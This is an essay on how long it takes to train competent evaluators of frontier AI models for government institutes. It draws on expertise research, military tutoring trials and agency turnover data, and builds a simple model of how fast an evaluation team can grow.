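All of these agencies assume that people judge better after more practice, but psychologists have found that this is true only in some jobs. Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors in expert judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions in seconds, tried to work out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have practiced in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and neonatal nurses often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and people who forecast politics years ahead do not. Kahneman and Klein warn that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition can be trusted, because people feel equally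 sure in both kinds of job.

AI evaluators get far more feedback than nuclear weapons designers did. The United States carried out about 15 nuclear tests a year in the 1980s. If 60 designers had shared them equally, each would have had one test every four years, although they also learned from their colleagues' tests. An evaluator who reads 100 transcripts a week reads 4,400 in a working year.

But quick feedback is not always clear. Suppose a trainee rewrites a prompt and the model then solves six tasks out of ten instead of five. Chance alone often produces such a difference, but the trainee will be tempted to credit the new prompt. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 50 to 60 percent, he would need about 390 attempts with each prompt. At $10 an attempt, that would cost $7,800. Trainees who can't afford this may quickly form many unfounded beliefs about prompts,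 and more practice would only make them more confident in those beliefs.

The quality of the feedback also depends on what the evaluator is trying to judge.

| Question | When the evaluator finds out | Should practice help? |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model pass this task? | Within minutes or hours | Yes |
| Did a broken tool cause this failure? | Within days, after a repair and a rerun | Yes |
| Will a better scaffold raise the score? | After days or weeks of work | Yes, if there are enough attempts |
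| Is this score close to the best the model can do? | Months later if someone does better, otherwise never | Not much |
| Would this ability lead to serious harm? | Rarely, one hopes | Hardly at all |

A minister cares most about the last two questions, on which evaluators get the worst feedback. If no other team tries to beat a score, a bad judgment about elicitation looks just like a good one. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasts anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who hear little about the illnesses they fail to spot. Evaluators likewise soon see the effects of their work when they debug a harness, but hear little about the capabilities they missed when they certify that a model can't do something.

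Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have this problem too. A badly run bank may survive for years, and a reactor with a neglected fault will usually not have an accident. When a qualification board passes a new inspector, its members know that the inspector reasons as they do, but not whether their shared judgments are correct. Two or three years is therefore the time it takes to gain other inspectors' acceptance. That acceptance is useful because it makes inspections more consistent, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than the official certificates suggest.

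AI institutes can improve on the training of nuclear inspectors by using planted faults and password-locked models, since a nuclear regulator can't damage a working reactor to see whether a trainee notices. Practicing on these models gives evaluators the clear feedback on elicitation that Kahneman and Klein ask for and that ordinary work does not provide.

### How fast the knowledge goes out of date

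The regularity condition is also hard to meet because AI models change every few months. A model behaves fairly consistently from week to week, so an evaluator can learn how it behaves, but its successor may behave differently, as the change in prompting between GPT-4o and GPT-5 showed.

Nuclear inspectors' knowledge stays current much longer. According to the NRC's inspector general, reactor inspectors must take refresher training every three years, and reviewers and project managers every six. In the auditors' survey, 67 percent of respondents said they kept track of their training deadlines themselves, and 25 percent said they got no reminder at all. This arrangement is probably adequate because reactors change slowly. An inspector who changes speciality, however, has up to two years to qualify again, with credit for whatever the two jobs have in common.

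When knowledge goes out of date, each year of experience adds less to an evaluator's useful knowledge than the year before. Suppose he learns the same amount every year, and half of what he knows about models at any time becomes useless within h years. His useful knowledge then approaches a maximum, at which old knowledge becomes useless as fast as he gains new knowledge. After t years he has a share 1 − 2^(−t/h) of that maximum.

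| Half-life of the knowledge | Share of maximum after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 98% | about 100% |
| 1 year | 50% | 88% | about 100% |
| 3 years | 21% | 50% | 90% |
| 10 years | 7% | 19% | 50% |

If knowledge of models has a half-life of one year, an evaluator with three years' experience has nearly as much useful knowledge as one with ten. An evaluator who stops practising for a year loses half of what they knew about models. A ten-year apprenticeship makes sense only if most of the knowledge lasts for many years, as it may in weapons design.

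Nobody has measured how quickly an evaluator's skills go out of date, and the rate surely differs from one part of the job to another. Tricks for getting a particular model to use its tools may stay useful for six months. Skills in statistics, experimental design and network security last for decades, and the habit of distrusting a surprising score probably does too. An institute could therefore hire people who already have the lasting skills and use its limited time with new models to teach the rest.

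### Judging without being able to do

Nuclear inspectors learn to inspect reactors rather than run them, and most bank examiners have never managed a bank. Regulators evidently don't think assessors have to be able to do the job they assess. Technical knowledge is not enough either, because inspecting is a separate skill. At the NRC, a technical expert who hasn't qualified as an inspector may help with an inspection only under the guidance of someone who has.

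Collins and Evans go further in their work on interactional expertise, claiming that people can learn to make technical judgments through conversation alone. They and their colleagues tested part of this claim in *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006) with a version of the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed as a test for computers. A judge who has some ability or experience puts written questions to two people, one who shares it and one who pretends to, and tries to work out which is which.

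Colour-blind people were good at passing as people who see colours normally, presumably because they had spent their lives among people who talk about colour. People without perfect pitch were much easier to catch when they pretended to have it, since few of them had lived among people who have it. The comparison suggests that immersion made the difference, rather than a general talent for bluffing.

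Collins then took the test himself. A specialist in gravitational waves set seven questions, and Collins and a physicist from the field answered them. Nine other physicists in the field read the two sets of answers. Seven could not tell which set was Collins's, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

The result is impressive, but it comes from one man and nine judges. Collins had also been following the field since the early 1970s, so it is not evidence that an official could learn to talk like a specialist in a few months. Nor does the experiment show when he reached that level. He was studying the physicists rather than taking a course, and may have reached it decades earlier.

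The game also tests something slightly different from what a government needs. A person who can pass for a physicist in conversation has shown that he understands how physicists think, which probably helps him follow their disputes and notice a strange argument. He may still be unable to tell from a noisy measurement whether the apparatus was faulty. The judges compared the answers with what a specialist would say, so the game, like a qualification board, measures agreement with experts.

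For AI institutes, this supports a limited version of the claim. Evaluators don't need to be able to build a frontier model, just as inspectors don't need to be able to build a reactor. But eliciting a model's abilities is practical work, and the imitation tests give no evidence that anyone can learn it by talking.

An institute could plant errors in a set of reports, give the same set to working evaluators and to the officials who review its reports, and count how many errors each group finds. This test would be more direct than Collins's.

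## Ways to shorten the training

An official training time shows how long an agency allows people to learn a job, and agencies rarely check whether people could learn it faster. The American armed forces checked this using two computer-based tutors for jobs in which experts had about ten years' experience. Researchers gave less experienced people three to sixteen weeks of coaching, then gave them and the experts the same problems to solve.

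### Twenty hours at a simulated test station

When a box of electronics from an F-15 fighter stopped working, the US Air Force sent it to a repair shop. There, a technician connected it to a test station, a large machine that fed the box the signals it would have received in flight and measured its output. The fault might be in the box, the cables or the station itself, and technicians could see very little of what the station was doing. Gott (1995), in *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs*, estimates that technicians took eight to ten years to become expert.

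Trainees spent only part of that time learning. Parker explains in *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* that the shops' first priority was to keep aircraft flying. To save time and avoid damaging expensive equipment, they often gave the hardest faults to their most experienced people, so trainees missed the problems that would have taught them most. An AI institute could easily do the same when a minister wants an answer quickly.

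Air Force researchers and the University of Pittsburgh built a tutor called SHERLOCK, which simulated the test station and set trainees 34 faults in a fixed order. Trainees who got stuck could ask for hints at up to five levels, from a recap of what they had done to detailed instructions for the next step. After each problem, the program showed them the strengths and weaknesses of their solution.

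The first field test involved 32 technicians at two air bases. Researchers paired people with similar test scores and randomly chose one of each pair to use the tutor, for an average of 20 hours over about three weeks. The others continued their ordinary on-the-job training. In the main test, technicians talked an examiner through their search for a fault. Before the training, the tutored group averaged 56 points and the control group 53. Afterwards the tutored group led by about 20 points, and five to six months later it still led by about 15.

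The tutored technicians had 28 months' experience on average, but after tutoring they scored about as well as a group with 114 months. On that comparison, 20 hours of tutoring replaced about seven years of experience. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) cites a lower figure from later work on SHERLOCK, in which 20 to 25 hours produced about as much improvement on difficult, rare faults as four years on the job. Both figures describe performance on a test of fault-finding, and someone with nine years' experience has presumably learned things that the test didn't measure.

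Gott then tested an improved version at three bases with 18 tutored technicians, 23 controls and 13 "masters", who averaged more than ten years' experience. This time the researchers also tested everyone on a piece of equipment that was new to them.

| Average score | Controls | Tutored | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar equipment, first spoken test | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Familiar equipment, second spoken test | 58 | 91 | 86 |
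| Familiar equipment, written test | 75 | 87 | 86 |
| New equipment, spoken test | 55 | 82 | 91 |
| New equipment, written test | 72 | 80 | 88 |

The tutored technicians did at least as well as the masters on the equipment they had practised with, but the masters were 8 or 9 points ahead on the new equipment. Tutoring had closed three quarters of the gap between controls and masters on the spoken test and half of it on the written one. AI evaluators face a somewhat unfamiliar model every few months, so the scores on new equipment are the better guide for them.

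Tutored technicians also replaced far fewer parts at random, which technicians do when they run out of ideas, but they were no better than the control group at avoiding unsafe actions. An institute that copied this kind of training would still have to teach its staff separately how to keep a test away from real networks.

### Sixteen weeks against nine years

DARPA, the American defence research agency, later paid for a more ambitious tutor. The Digital Tutor was meant to turn Navy recruits with no experience of computer networks into experts in 16 weeks, the time the Navy already allowed for initial job training. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the US government, compared 12 graduates with 12 people from a 35-week classroom course and 12 experienced technicians whose commanders had picked them as especially capable.

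| | Digital Tutor | Classroom course | Experienced technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or experience | 16 weeks | 35 weeks | 9.6 years on average |
| Network faults solved, of those attempted | 104 of 140 | 33 of 87 | 52 of 100 |
| Unnecessary steps per fault | 0.48 | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| Knowledge test, points | 272 | 164 | 132 |
| Security exercise, share of points | 44% | 45% | 69% |

The tutored sailors solved twice as many faults as people with nearly ten years' experience. They worked on real Navy software in teams of three, and senior technicians scored the results. This is better evidence than a written exam because the task closely resembled the job.

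IDA has published very different effect sizes for this advantage in troubleshooting. *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012), an earlier draft report on the same test, gives 0.85, while the 2014 report gives 4.19. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. The draft figure matches a calculation based on the variation in scores from one fault to the next. The later report used the variation between teams' total scores, which is much smaller because each total averages out easy and hard faults. Both calculations are legitimate, but 4.19 makes the tutor sound implausibly effective, and it depends on only four teams in each group. The number of faults solved is easier to interpret.

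The 2014 report's summary also overstates one result. It lists the tutored teams' lead over the experienced teams in avoiding harmful changes as significant at the 0.0001 level. The detailed table gives only 0.05, and a comparison of all three groups found no significant difference.

Another reason for caution is that the study did not assign people to groups at random. The test problems also came from a database of over 20,000 faults that technicians at sea had been unable to fix and had referred to experts ashore, so they were partly selected for being hard for experienced people. And the tutored sailors had just finished a broad course, while technicians on large ships often specialise in one area. Even so, only a large bias could explain a two-to-one difference, and the classroom graduates, who had also just finished a course, did much worse.

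### What the tutors needed first

Both tutors gave people many hard cases in a short time, with quick feedback. The Digital Tutor also made learners explain their reasoning by asking why something had or hadn't worked, even when they were right. It rarely gave direct hints or correct answers. It gave fast learners harder problems until the time for each topic ran out. These methods supply the quick, clear feedback that people need to develop reliable judgement.

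But building these tutoring programs required people who already had the expertise. SHERLOCK came out of more than ten years of research, in which Gott and her colleagues observed and interviewed hundreds of technicians. DARPA spent about half of the Digital Tutor's budget finding people who were expert in both a subject and one-on-one teaching, and having them teach a full 16-week course. The developers auditioned candidates in half-hour lessons, chose 24 tutors and recorded their teaching as a model for the software.

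The sailors lacked a good tutor for the security exercise. The Navy recalled the main security expert soon after the human-taught course began, and the replacements, who knew less about both security and tutoring, taught much of the subject in lectures. The tutored sailors then scored well below the experienced technicians, first in the human-taught version and again with the finished software. Neither gap was statistically significant, but with four teams on each side, even a large gap could easily fall short of significance.

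For the Digital Tutor to be useful, the work it taught also had to stay the same while the tutor was being built. The first week of the course was ready by April 2009, and IDA tested the complete course in March and April 2012. The Navy systems in that test still ran Windows XP, which was more than ten years old. The British AI institute has existed for three years, and a tutor that its staff had started building in 2023 would have taught people to test models that hardly anyone uses now.

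The Navy could also spread the cost over about 2,000 new technicians a year. An AI institute might recruit ten or twenty evaluators a year, which is too few to justify software on that scale, but it could probably do without the software. In the earlier test of the human-taught course, 12 sailors with 16 weeks of mostly one-to-one teaching scored 121 points at troubleshooting, while technicians with an average of 7.2 years in the fleet scored 89. That difference was not statistically significant either, but the sailors seem to have at least kept up with the experienced technicians.

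For AI evaluators, the simplest version of this would be a set of old test runs with known faults and a good evaluator to discuss them with. If trainees finished all 34 of SHERLOCK's problems in 20 hours, they spent about 35 minutes on each. An institute could collect 34 comparable cases from published accounts and its own records, including a harness that discards the model's reasoning, too small a token budget, refusals that look like inability, and a task that reveals its answer. Such cases teach people to distrust a score and investigate it, which should stay useful longer than any trick for prompting a particular model.

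Fletcher reports in *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise* that participants in a 2017 workshop agreed digital tutors were ready for wider use. There seems to be no published trial of a digital tutor for AI evaluators.

### What a manual covers

Writing guidance takes less work than tutoring, and evaluators have recently written a lot of it. In July 2026, the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of AI institutes that includes those of Britain, the United States and the European Union, agreed on a best-practice document. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade, which are probably the first tests a new team will run.

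A newcomer who follows the document first states why the test is necessary and exactly which ability it should measure. Then he surveys the public benchmarks, many of which are included in free software such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. He reads some of the questions and checks whether they are too easy or too hard to distinguish between the models. He also considers whether there are enough questions to detect a difference, and whether the models may have seen the answers in training. Each time he changes a prompt or a scoring rule, he records what he changed, why, and what happened to the results.

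This should save a new institute months of working out what to do, and with the shared software it doesn't have to write its own tools. The records would also help with teaching, because a trainee could read why a colleague changed a prompt and predict the effect before looking at the result.

But the document doesn't cover how to build a test, how to interpret the results, attempts to break safeguards, or most of what is specific to testing agents. These parts of the job seem to need the most judgement. Even within its scope, the document sometimes has to leave the decision to the evaluator. For example, evaluators should score every model's answers the same way, but whether they should give every model the same prompt depends on what they want to find out. ARC Prize and OpenAI gave different answers to nearly the same question about the harness for ARC-AGI-3, and both had good reasons.

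The Los Alamos laboratory organised material for everyone working on its new W93 warhead into an online collection with short knowledge tests. According to Gibson, the team behind the collection estimates that it saves each employee 55 hours of searching for information. Two engineers who used it praised it.

At 40 hours a week for 44 weeks a year, a person works 8,800 hours in five years, the shortest time that the laboratory's weapons physicists say they need to become productive. Saving 55 hours would cut that time by 0.6 percent, and the longest time they give by 0.3 percent, so it would hardly change when anyone became competent. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the W93 team includes engineers, who may not need as long as physicists. The estimate also covers only time spent searching. Good material might help people learn faster once they have found it, but the laboratory has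 published no figures on that. Across a team of 30, the saving would total 1,650 hours, nearly a year of one person's work, which could easily justify the effort of organising the files.

### Courses and fellowships

A course can save time by giving people practice that they would otherwise get by chance over several years. How much time it saves depends more on how it is taught than on how long it lasts. At an earlier stage of the Digital Tutor project, IDA tested 20 sailors who had spent seven weeks with the tutor and 20 who had finished a 19-week classroom course with laboratory exercises. Working alone on 15 network faults, the tutored sailors averaged 26.6 points. The classroom graduates averaged 5.7, and many of them scored zero.

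Even the tutored sailors earned only about a third of the 75 possible points. After seven weeks they were well ahead of those who took a conventional course, but they had not yet learned the job. A two-month fellowship in AI evaluation might similarly produce people who are useful under supervision, and an institute would be unwise to expect more.

Outcome data for such courses are often about the jobs people get afterwards. When the Digital Tutor's developers adapted it for military veterans, 97 people, most of them unemployed, completed an 18-week course. Within six months, all but one of those who looked for work in the field had found it, at a median salary of $73,000. Fletcher and Morrison note that employers paid roughly this much to a network administrator with three to five years' experience. The result is impressive, but there was no comparison group, and salary is only indirect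 evidence of skill.

The same problem would arise with AI fellowships. AI companies and institutes are short of evaluators, so a fellow who finds a job may have learned a great deal or may simply have been a strong applicant. No one seems to have published before-and-after scores for people who took a course in evaluating frontier models. The organisers could easily collect them by giving everyone a set of faulty transcripts on the first day and a different but equally difficult set on the last. Testing applicants they narrowly turned down would provide a rough comparison group.

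Much shorter courses may be enough for officials who commission tests or read the reports. Los Alamos offers an introduction to nuclear weapons with two online sessions and three half-days in a classroom. Gibson reports that 4,000 employees have taken it since 2019, many at their supervisors' suggestion. A course like this can teach officials the vocabulary, some of the history and whom to ask, but not how to judge a difficult result for themselves.

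### Secondments to and from companies

A secondment puts a trainee beside people who know how to get the most out of a model. The trainee sees which settings these colleagues change first and which results make them suspicious, including things they would never think to put in a manual. The best evidence that such contact matters is still Collins's study of lasers, in which every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had built a working one. Nobody seems to have measured how much sooner government evaluators become competent if they spend six months at an AI company.

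Seconding an evaluator to a company puts his independence at risk. He may hope for a job there, where the pay is much higher, or become reluctant to criticise people he has worked with. A less obvious risk is that he adopts the company's standard for when to stop looking for a capability. If its testers usually give up after two weeks, he may return believing that two weeks is enough, and nobody at the institute will know enough to correct him.

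To reduce these risks, the institute should pay the secondee's whole salary and not let him sign off on the host company's models for a year or so after he returns. The waiting period is hard on a small institute, since only a few companies make frontier models and each secondee is unavailable to sign off on one company's models. Sending people to different companies would help, and would also show the institute where the companies' methods differ.

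An AI company could also lend an engineer to a government for a few months to prepare cases and teach, without giving anyone access to its unreleased models. In a similar arrangement, three experienced Air Force technicians joined Gott's laboratory to help build the tutor, and she writes that they soon became valued scientific colleagues. One engineer could teach ten trainees at once, while seconding a trainee to a company trains only one person. But the company could recall its engineer at any time, as the Navy recalled the Digital Tutor's security expert. An institute should therefore record the lessons and have one of its staff learn to teach them from the start.

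### Help from AI systems

AI systems could save evaluators more time than any of these methods, because they can try thousands of prompts, draft new tasks, or read transcripts and point out the suspicious ones. The British institute's red team already has a program that sends prompts automatically, and researchers have written rubrics that a language model can use to look for broken tests. A trainee with such tools can produce results much earlier, but it is less clear whether he also becomes competent earlier.

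One of the few controlled experiments on novices doing skilled practical work with AI help is a randomised trial published in 2026. Its 153 participants attempted a series of procedures in a wet laboratory, where people handle liquids and living material. Help from AI models did not raise the completion rate for the core task, which was 5.2 percent with the help and 6.6 percent without it.

If the two groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without. With so few successes, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. AI help could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The core task was probably so hard for novices that their results show little about how much the models helped.

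The models also dated from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind and found that such trials have trouble keeping up with changes in AI. Models may change during a study, participants differ in how well they use AI, and the ordinary tools available to the comparison group keep improving. The interviewees' studies had a median of 110 participants, so small numbers are a common problem. Evaluating a model is also mostly computer work, where an AI system can carry out a step itself, whereas in a laboratory it can only tell someone what to do.

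Experts seem to gain more. In its study at Anthropic, METR estimated that AI was helping the company improve its models about twice as fast. The people there could already do the work, so they could give an AI system a sensible task and recognise a bad answer. The two studies also differ in their models, tasks and methods, so they don't show that skill made the difference. But they make it risky to assume that an assistant that doubles an expert's output will turn a beginner into an expert.

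### Who checks the assistant

An evaluator who can't judge a transcript can't tell whether an AI system has judged it correctly. The international network's document recommends that evaluators compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample and check the automated grader for bias. These checks work only if the institute has people who can judge transcripts reliably.

Suppose an assistant reads 4,400 transcripts, about as many as one person could read in a year, and reports no faults. An experienced evaluator rereads 100 of them, chosen at random, and agrees with every verdict. About 3 percent of the transcripts, or 132, could still be faulty. If the evaluator has never seen that kind of fault, the number could be much higher, because he and the assistant would both miss it and still agree.

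Planted faults are a better check, since whoever plants them knows the right answer. An institute can give the assistant 50 transcripts with known faults among several hundred sound ones, then count the faults it misses and the false alarms it raises. A fairly inexperienced person can do the counting. But people can plant only faults they have already thought of, so someone still has to look for new ones in the ordinary way.

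The Air Force had a similar problem in the 1980s, when it tried to reduce its need for skilled technicians with step-by-step manuals and machines that diagnosed their own faults. Parker writes that designers couldn't foresee every fault, and that relying on these aids gave technicians a false sense of security. It also kept them from developing the skill they needed when the aids failed. SHERLOCK was partly a response to these problems. An AI institute that lets software read all its transcripts could have the same trouble in a few years, when its senior staff leave and their successors have only approved the software's conclusions.

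A trainee might avoid much of this by reading the transcript and writing down his own verdict before he sees the assistant's. He then gets practice and feedback from the same case. When the two verdicts disagree, he investigates, and a senior colleague looks at the cases he can't settle. Like SHERLOCK, the assistant could offer a small hint first and more detail only if he asks. In 2014 Fletcher and Morrison thought a tutor able to hold a full conversation was still out of reach. Language models can now hold such a conversation, which could make a tutor for a small institute much cheaper than the Navy's, provided that experts supply the cases and check the answers.

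An institute could have trainees judge perhaps 20 transcripts a week unaided while a software assistant screens the rest. This would save less time at first than letting the assistant do all the reading. But when trainees and the assistant disagreed, the institute could record which was right more often and how that changed as the trainees gained experience.

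## A worked estimate of how long a competent team takes to form

A team can grow only as fast as its competent members can teach newcomers and keep them. Even if one person can learn to evaluate AI models in two years, a team of ten evaluators may need much longer to grow to fifty. A simple model shows roughly how much longer, but it is an illustration, not a forecast, because AI institutes have not published the necessary figures.

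Suppose each competent evaluator trains r newcomers at a time, training takes T years, and a share q of evaluators and trainees leaves each year. With r = 1, a team of 10 takes on 10 trainees. If training takes two years and 20 percent leave each year, 64 percent of the 20 remain at the end, which makes about 13 competent people, who then take on 13 trainees. Each cohort, or group that trains together, multiplies the number of competent staff by (1 + r)(1 − q)^T.

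| Trainees per evaluator (r) | Years of training (T) | Growth per cohort | Cohorts needed | Years from 10 people to at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.28 times | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.92 times | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.79 times | 3 | 1.5 |

The fourteen-year estimate is longer than the ten years that weapons designers said they needed to train one person fully. Growth is slow because 7 of the first 20 people leave before the first cohort finishes training. If training takes two years, each evaluator has to teach an average of 0.56 newcomers per cohort to keep the team the same size. If training takes three years and each evaluator has one trainee, the team grows by 2 percent per cohort and needs more than two centuries to reach 50.

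The six-month case looks much better, but the team it produces is very inexperienced. After a year and a half the institute has 57 evaluators, but only about 7 are from the original ten, and half have just finished training. If six months was too short, the institute would have passed on its early mistakes three times.

### Hiring people who already know the job

An institute can also hire experienced evaluators, as UK AISI did. Suppose it has one trainee per evaluator, trains each cohort for two years, and hires five experienced people at the end of each year. About nine of the ten people hired over two years are still there when the cohort finishes. The team grows from 10 to 22 after two years, 37 after four and 56 after six, whereas it would take fourteen years to pass 50 without these hires. With two hires a year instead of five, it would take ten years.

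Hiring does not replace training in this model. If the institute hired five people a year and trained nobody, it would never have more than 25 people, because at that size five would leave every year.

Experienced people are also not always ready to start. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which trains and employs air traffic controllers, accepts applicants with previous experience, mostly from the military. According to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), 1,339 of them applied in the 2023 financial year and 243 reached an air traffic facility. Those 243 skipped the FAA's academy but still had to train on the job. AI institutes recruit from a far smaller pool, and several governments want the same people.

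### How many people leave

Twenty percent a year is high for a large public body. *Civil Service Statistics* (Markson 2026) reports that 6.9 percent of British civil servants left in 2025–26, the lowest rate in five years. Another 11,855 moved between departments, and including them raises the rate to about 9 percent. These moves count here because an institute that loses an evaluator to another department still has to replace that person.

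Some departments lose people much faster. *Moving on* (2019), a report by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, found that several departments, including the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, lost a quarter of their staff each year. The think tank's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* gives a rate of over 50 percent for the health department in 2022–23, when people who had joined during the pandemic moved on. An AI institute that recruits in an emergency and offers a two-year "tour of duty" could lose people at a similar rate. At 50 percent turnover and two years of training, each evaluator would need three trainees to keep the team from shrinking.

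American technical agencies have mostly been somewhere in between. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General, 481 staff, or about 8 percent, left the bank regulator in 2025, not counting those who accepted offers to resign or retire early. A commissioner of the nuclear regulator, the NRC, told senators in May 2026 that 510 people had left in 16 months and 59 had joined, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, says the agency had about 2,800 staff at the beginning of 2025, so it was losing about 14 percent a year. The FAA expects to lose a smaller share of its certified controllers. The losses projected in its *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2025–2028* (2025) come to about 6 percent a year, excluding trainees who fail.

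### How many trainees each expert has

Agencies rarely publish the number of trainees per mentor, but some publish the share of staff in training. The FAA aims to keep trainees below 35 percent of all controllers, or 0.54 trainees per certified controller, according to its *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan* (2021). In April 2026 the FAA had about 11,000 certified controllers and 4,000 people in training, a ratio of 0.36, according to *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. Among the nuclear staff whose records the NRC Office of the Inspector General checked, the ratio was 0.38.

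These ratios are all well below the one trainee per expert in the first case. One reason is that facilities can take on only so many trainees before training gets slower or worse, as the FAA acknowledges. Another is that established agencies mainly replace people who leave and don't need to grow fivefold, so their ratios don't show how many trainees they could handle. When the FAA had to hire many replacements after the 1981 controllers' strike, trainees made up as much as 52 percent of the workforce, or 1.08 trainees for each certified controller.

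Here is the model again with these figures, still starting from 10 people.

| Source of the figures | Turnover (q) | Trainees per expert (r) | Years of training (T) | Growth per cohort | Years to at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British civil service turnover, FAA limit on trainees | 9% | 0.54 | 2 | 1.28 times | 14 |
| Controllers' turnover, FAA limit, FAA's longest training goal | 6% | 0.54 | 3 | 1.28 times | 21 |
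| NRC turnover and trainees | 14% | 0.38 | 2 | 1.02 times | Over 100 |
| Treasury turnover, one trainee each | 25% | 1 | 2 | 1.13 times | 28 |
| British civil service turnover, FAA's peak after the strike | 9% | 1.08 | 2 | 1.72 times | 6 |

The top row gives 14 years, the same as the invented case with 20 percent turnover. Ordinary public bodies lose fewer people than that case assumes, but they also train fewer, and the two differences happen to cancel out. To form a competent team much sooner, an institute would have to train people for six years at the rate the FAA reached after the strike.

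The FAA's plans allow a rough check of the formula. At the end of its 2025 financial year, the FAA had 11,695 certified controllers, including about 1,000 who were retraining after a move, and 3,137 new trainees. With 6 percent turnover and three years of training, the formula predicts 5.3 percent more certified controllers by 2028. The FAA projects 5.8 percent more, even with plans to hire 6,900 people in those three years.

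The match is closer than the model's assumptions justify. The model assumes that 83 percent of trainees will qualify, while the National Academies estimate that roughly 65 to 75 percent of new hires do. It also omits anyone hired after 2025 who qualifies before the end of 2028. These two errors push the result in opposite directions. The comparison is also with a projection rather than actual outcomes.

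### What the model leaves out

**Mentors' working time.** Experienced evaluators have less time for testing when they teach. If each trainee takes up 30 percent of a mentor's time, ten evaluators do the work of seven when they have one trainee each, and the work of four when they have two. The 6-year case in the first table could therefore leave a government with very little testing capacity at the beginning, when it may need that capacity most.

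Trainees do some useful work in return, and the FAA has decided to count them as fractions of a certified controller. But it warns that trainees who spend too much time on tasks they have already mastered take longer to learn the rest. An AI institute that gives its trainees all the routine tests would slow their training in the same way.

The formula counts everyone who stays for T years as competent. If only 70 percent of new hires qualify, as at the FAA, the estimate in the top row of the second table rises from 14 years to 18. Nearly half of the losses the FAA projects for 2025 to 2028 occur at its academy, before trainees take up any of the facility controllers' time. AI institutes could also screen people early, by testing applicants on old transcripts with known faults before assigning them a mentor.

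It also matters who leaves, because losing a mentor sets a growing team back more than losing a trainee. The team also loses the people the mentor would have taught. The FDIC's trainee examiners left at more than twice the rate of its examiners as a whole, of whom about 4 to 7 percent resigned each year between 2020 and 2023, according to Reg Report. At the NRC, many of those who left were senior staff with more than ten years there, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance worries that they had not passed on enough of what they knew.

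Air traffic controllers' skills can go out of date. Almost all the instructors at the FAA's academy are former controllers who have reached the age limit of 56. They can teach in classrooms and simulators, but they can't supervise a trainee handling real aircraft, partly because they are no longer up to date with practice at the trainee's facility. The FAA also requires experienced applicants to have worked as certified controllers for 52 consecutive weeks within the past five years.

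In the model, an evaluator whose knowledge is out of date counts as one who has left. If 10 percent of those who stay fall behind each year, growth in the top row drops from 28 percent per cohort to 3 percent. That is too pessimistic, because someone who has fallen behind can catch up faster than a beginner can learn. But catching up still takes time and access to new AI models.

The formula assumes that a larger team can always train more people, but a company may offer only a fixed number of places for model access, such as the six that Anthropic gave METR. If a government's institute could train only six people every two years and lost 20 percent of its staff a year, a team of 10 would never grow beyond 11. Training most people on open-weight models would avoid this limit.

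**Interruptions.** If a hiring freeze stops the institute in the 14-year case from taking on trainees for two years, it needs 20 years to reach 50 people, six more than without the freeze. The FAA blames its slow progress on budget cuts in 2013, a 35-day government shutdown in 2019 and the pandemic. Its controller workforce shrank by 6 percent over ten years while air traffic grew by about 10 percent, according to Congress's audit office (GAO 2025). A 2025 rule limited American agencies to hiring one person for every four who left, so a team under that rule could not grow.

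Small teams are also vulnerable to chance. If each of ten evaluators has a 20 percent chance of leaving in a given year, there is about a one-in-eight chance that four or more will leave in the first year. That would leave fewer people to train replacements, and each would have more testing to do.

### Which number changes the answer most

The next table changes one number at a time in two cases, the invented one (one trainee each, 20 percent turnover) and the one based on British turnover and the FAA's limit. In both cases, training takes two years, and a competent team takes 14 years to form before any number is changed.

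| Change | Invented case | Case with real figures |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the training time | 4 years | 5 years |
| Double the trainees per evaluator | 6 years | 6 years |
| Halve the turnover | 8 years | 10 years |
| Start with 20 people | 8 years | 8 years |

Training time matters most because with a shorter course, each cohort finishes sooner and fewer people leave before the end. The FAA cites a 2021 study in which tower simulators cut the time to certify controllers by up to 27 percent. Cutting two years of training by 27 percent would shorten the estimate in the case with real figures from 14 years to about 9.

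Doubling the number of trainees is nearly as effective, but it takes more mentor time and model access. Halving turnover helps less, though a government may find it easier because it can pay people more. The Institute for Government reports that Britain's digital and data staff can already earn more each year without changing jobs, and that the foreign office sets a minimum length of service for some posts. A bonus persuaded nearly 400 American controllers to stay when they could have retired.

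Lower turnover also limits the delay if a government underestimates training time, which nobody has measured for AI evaluators. If each trained evaluator takes one trainee at a time and 20 percent of the team leaves each year, a team of 10 reaches 50 in 4 years when training takes one year, in 14 years when it takes two, and in over 200 years when it takes three. With 9 percent turnover, the same team needs 3, 8 or 12 years.
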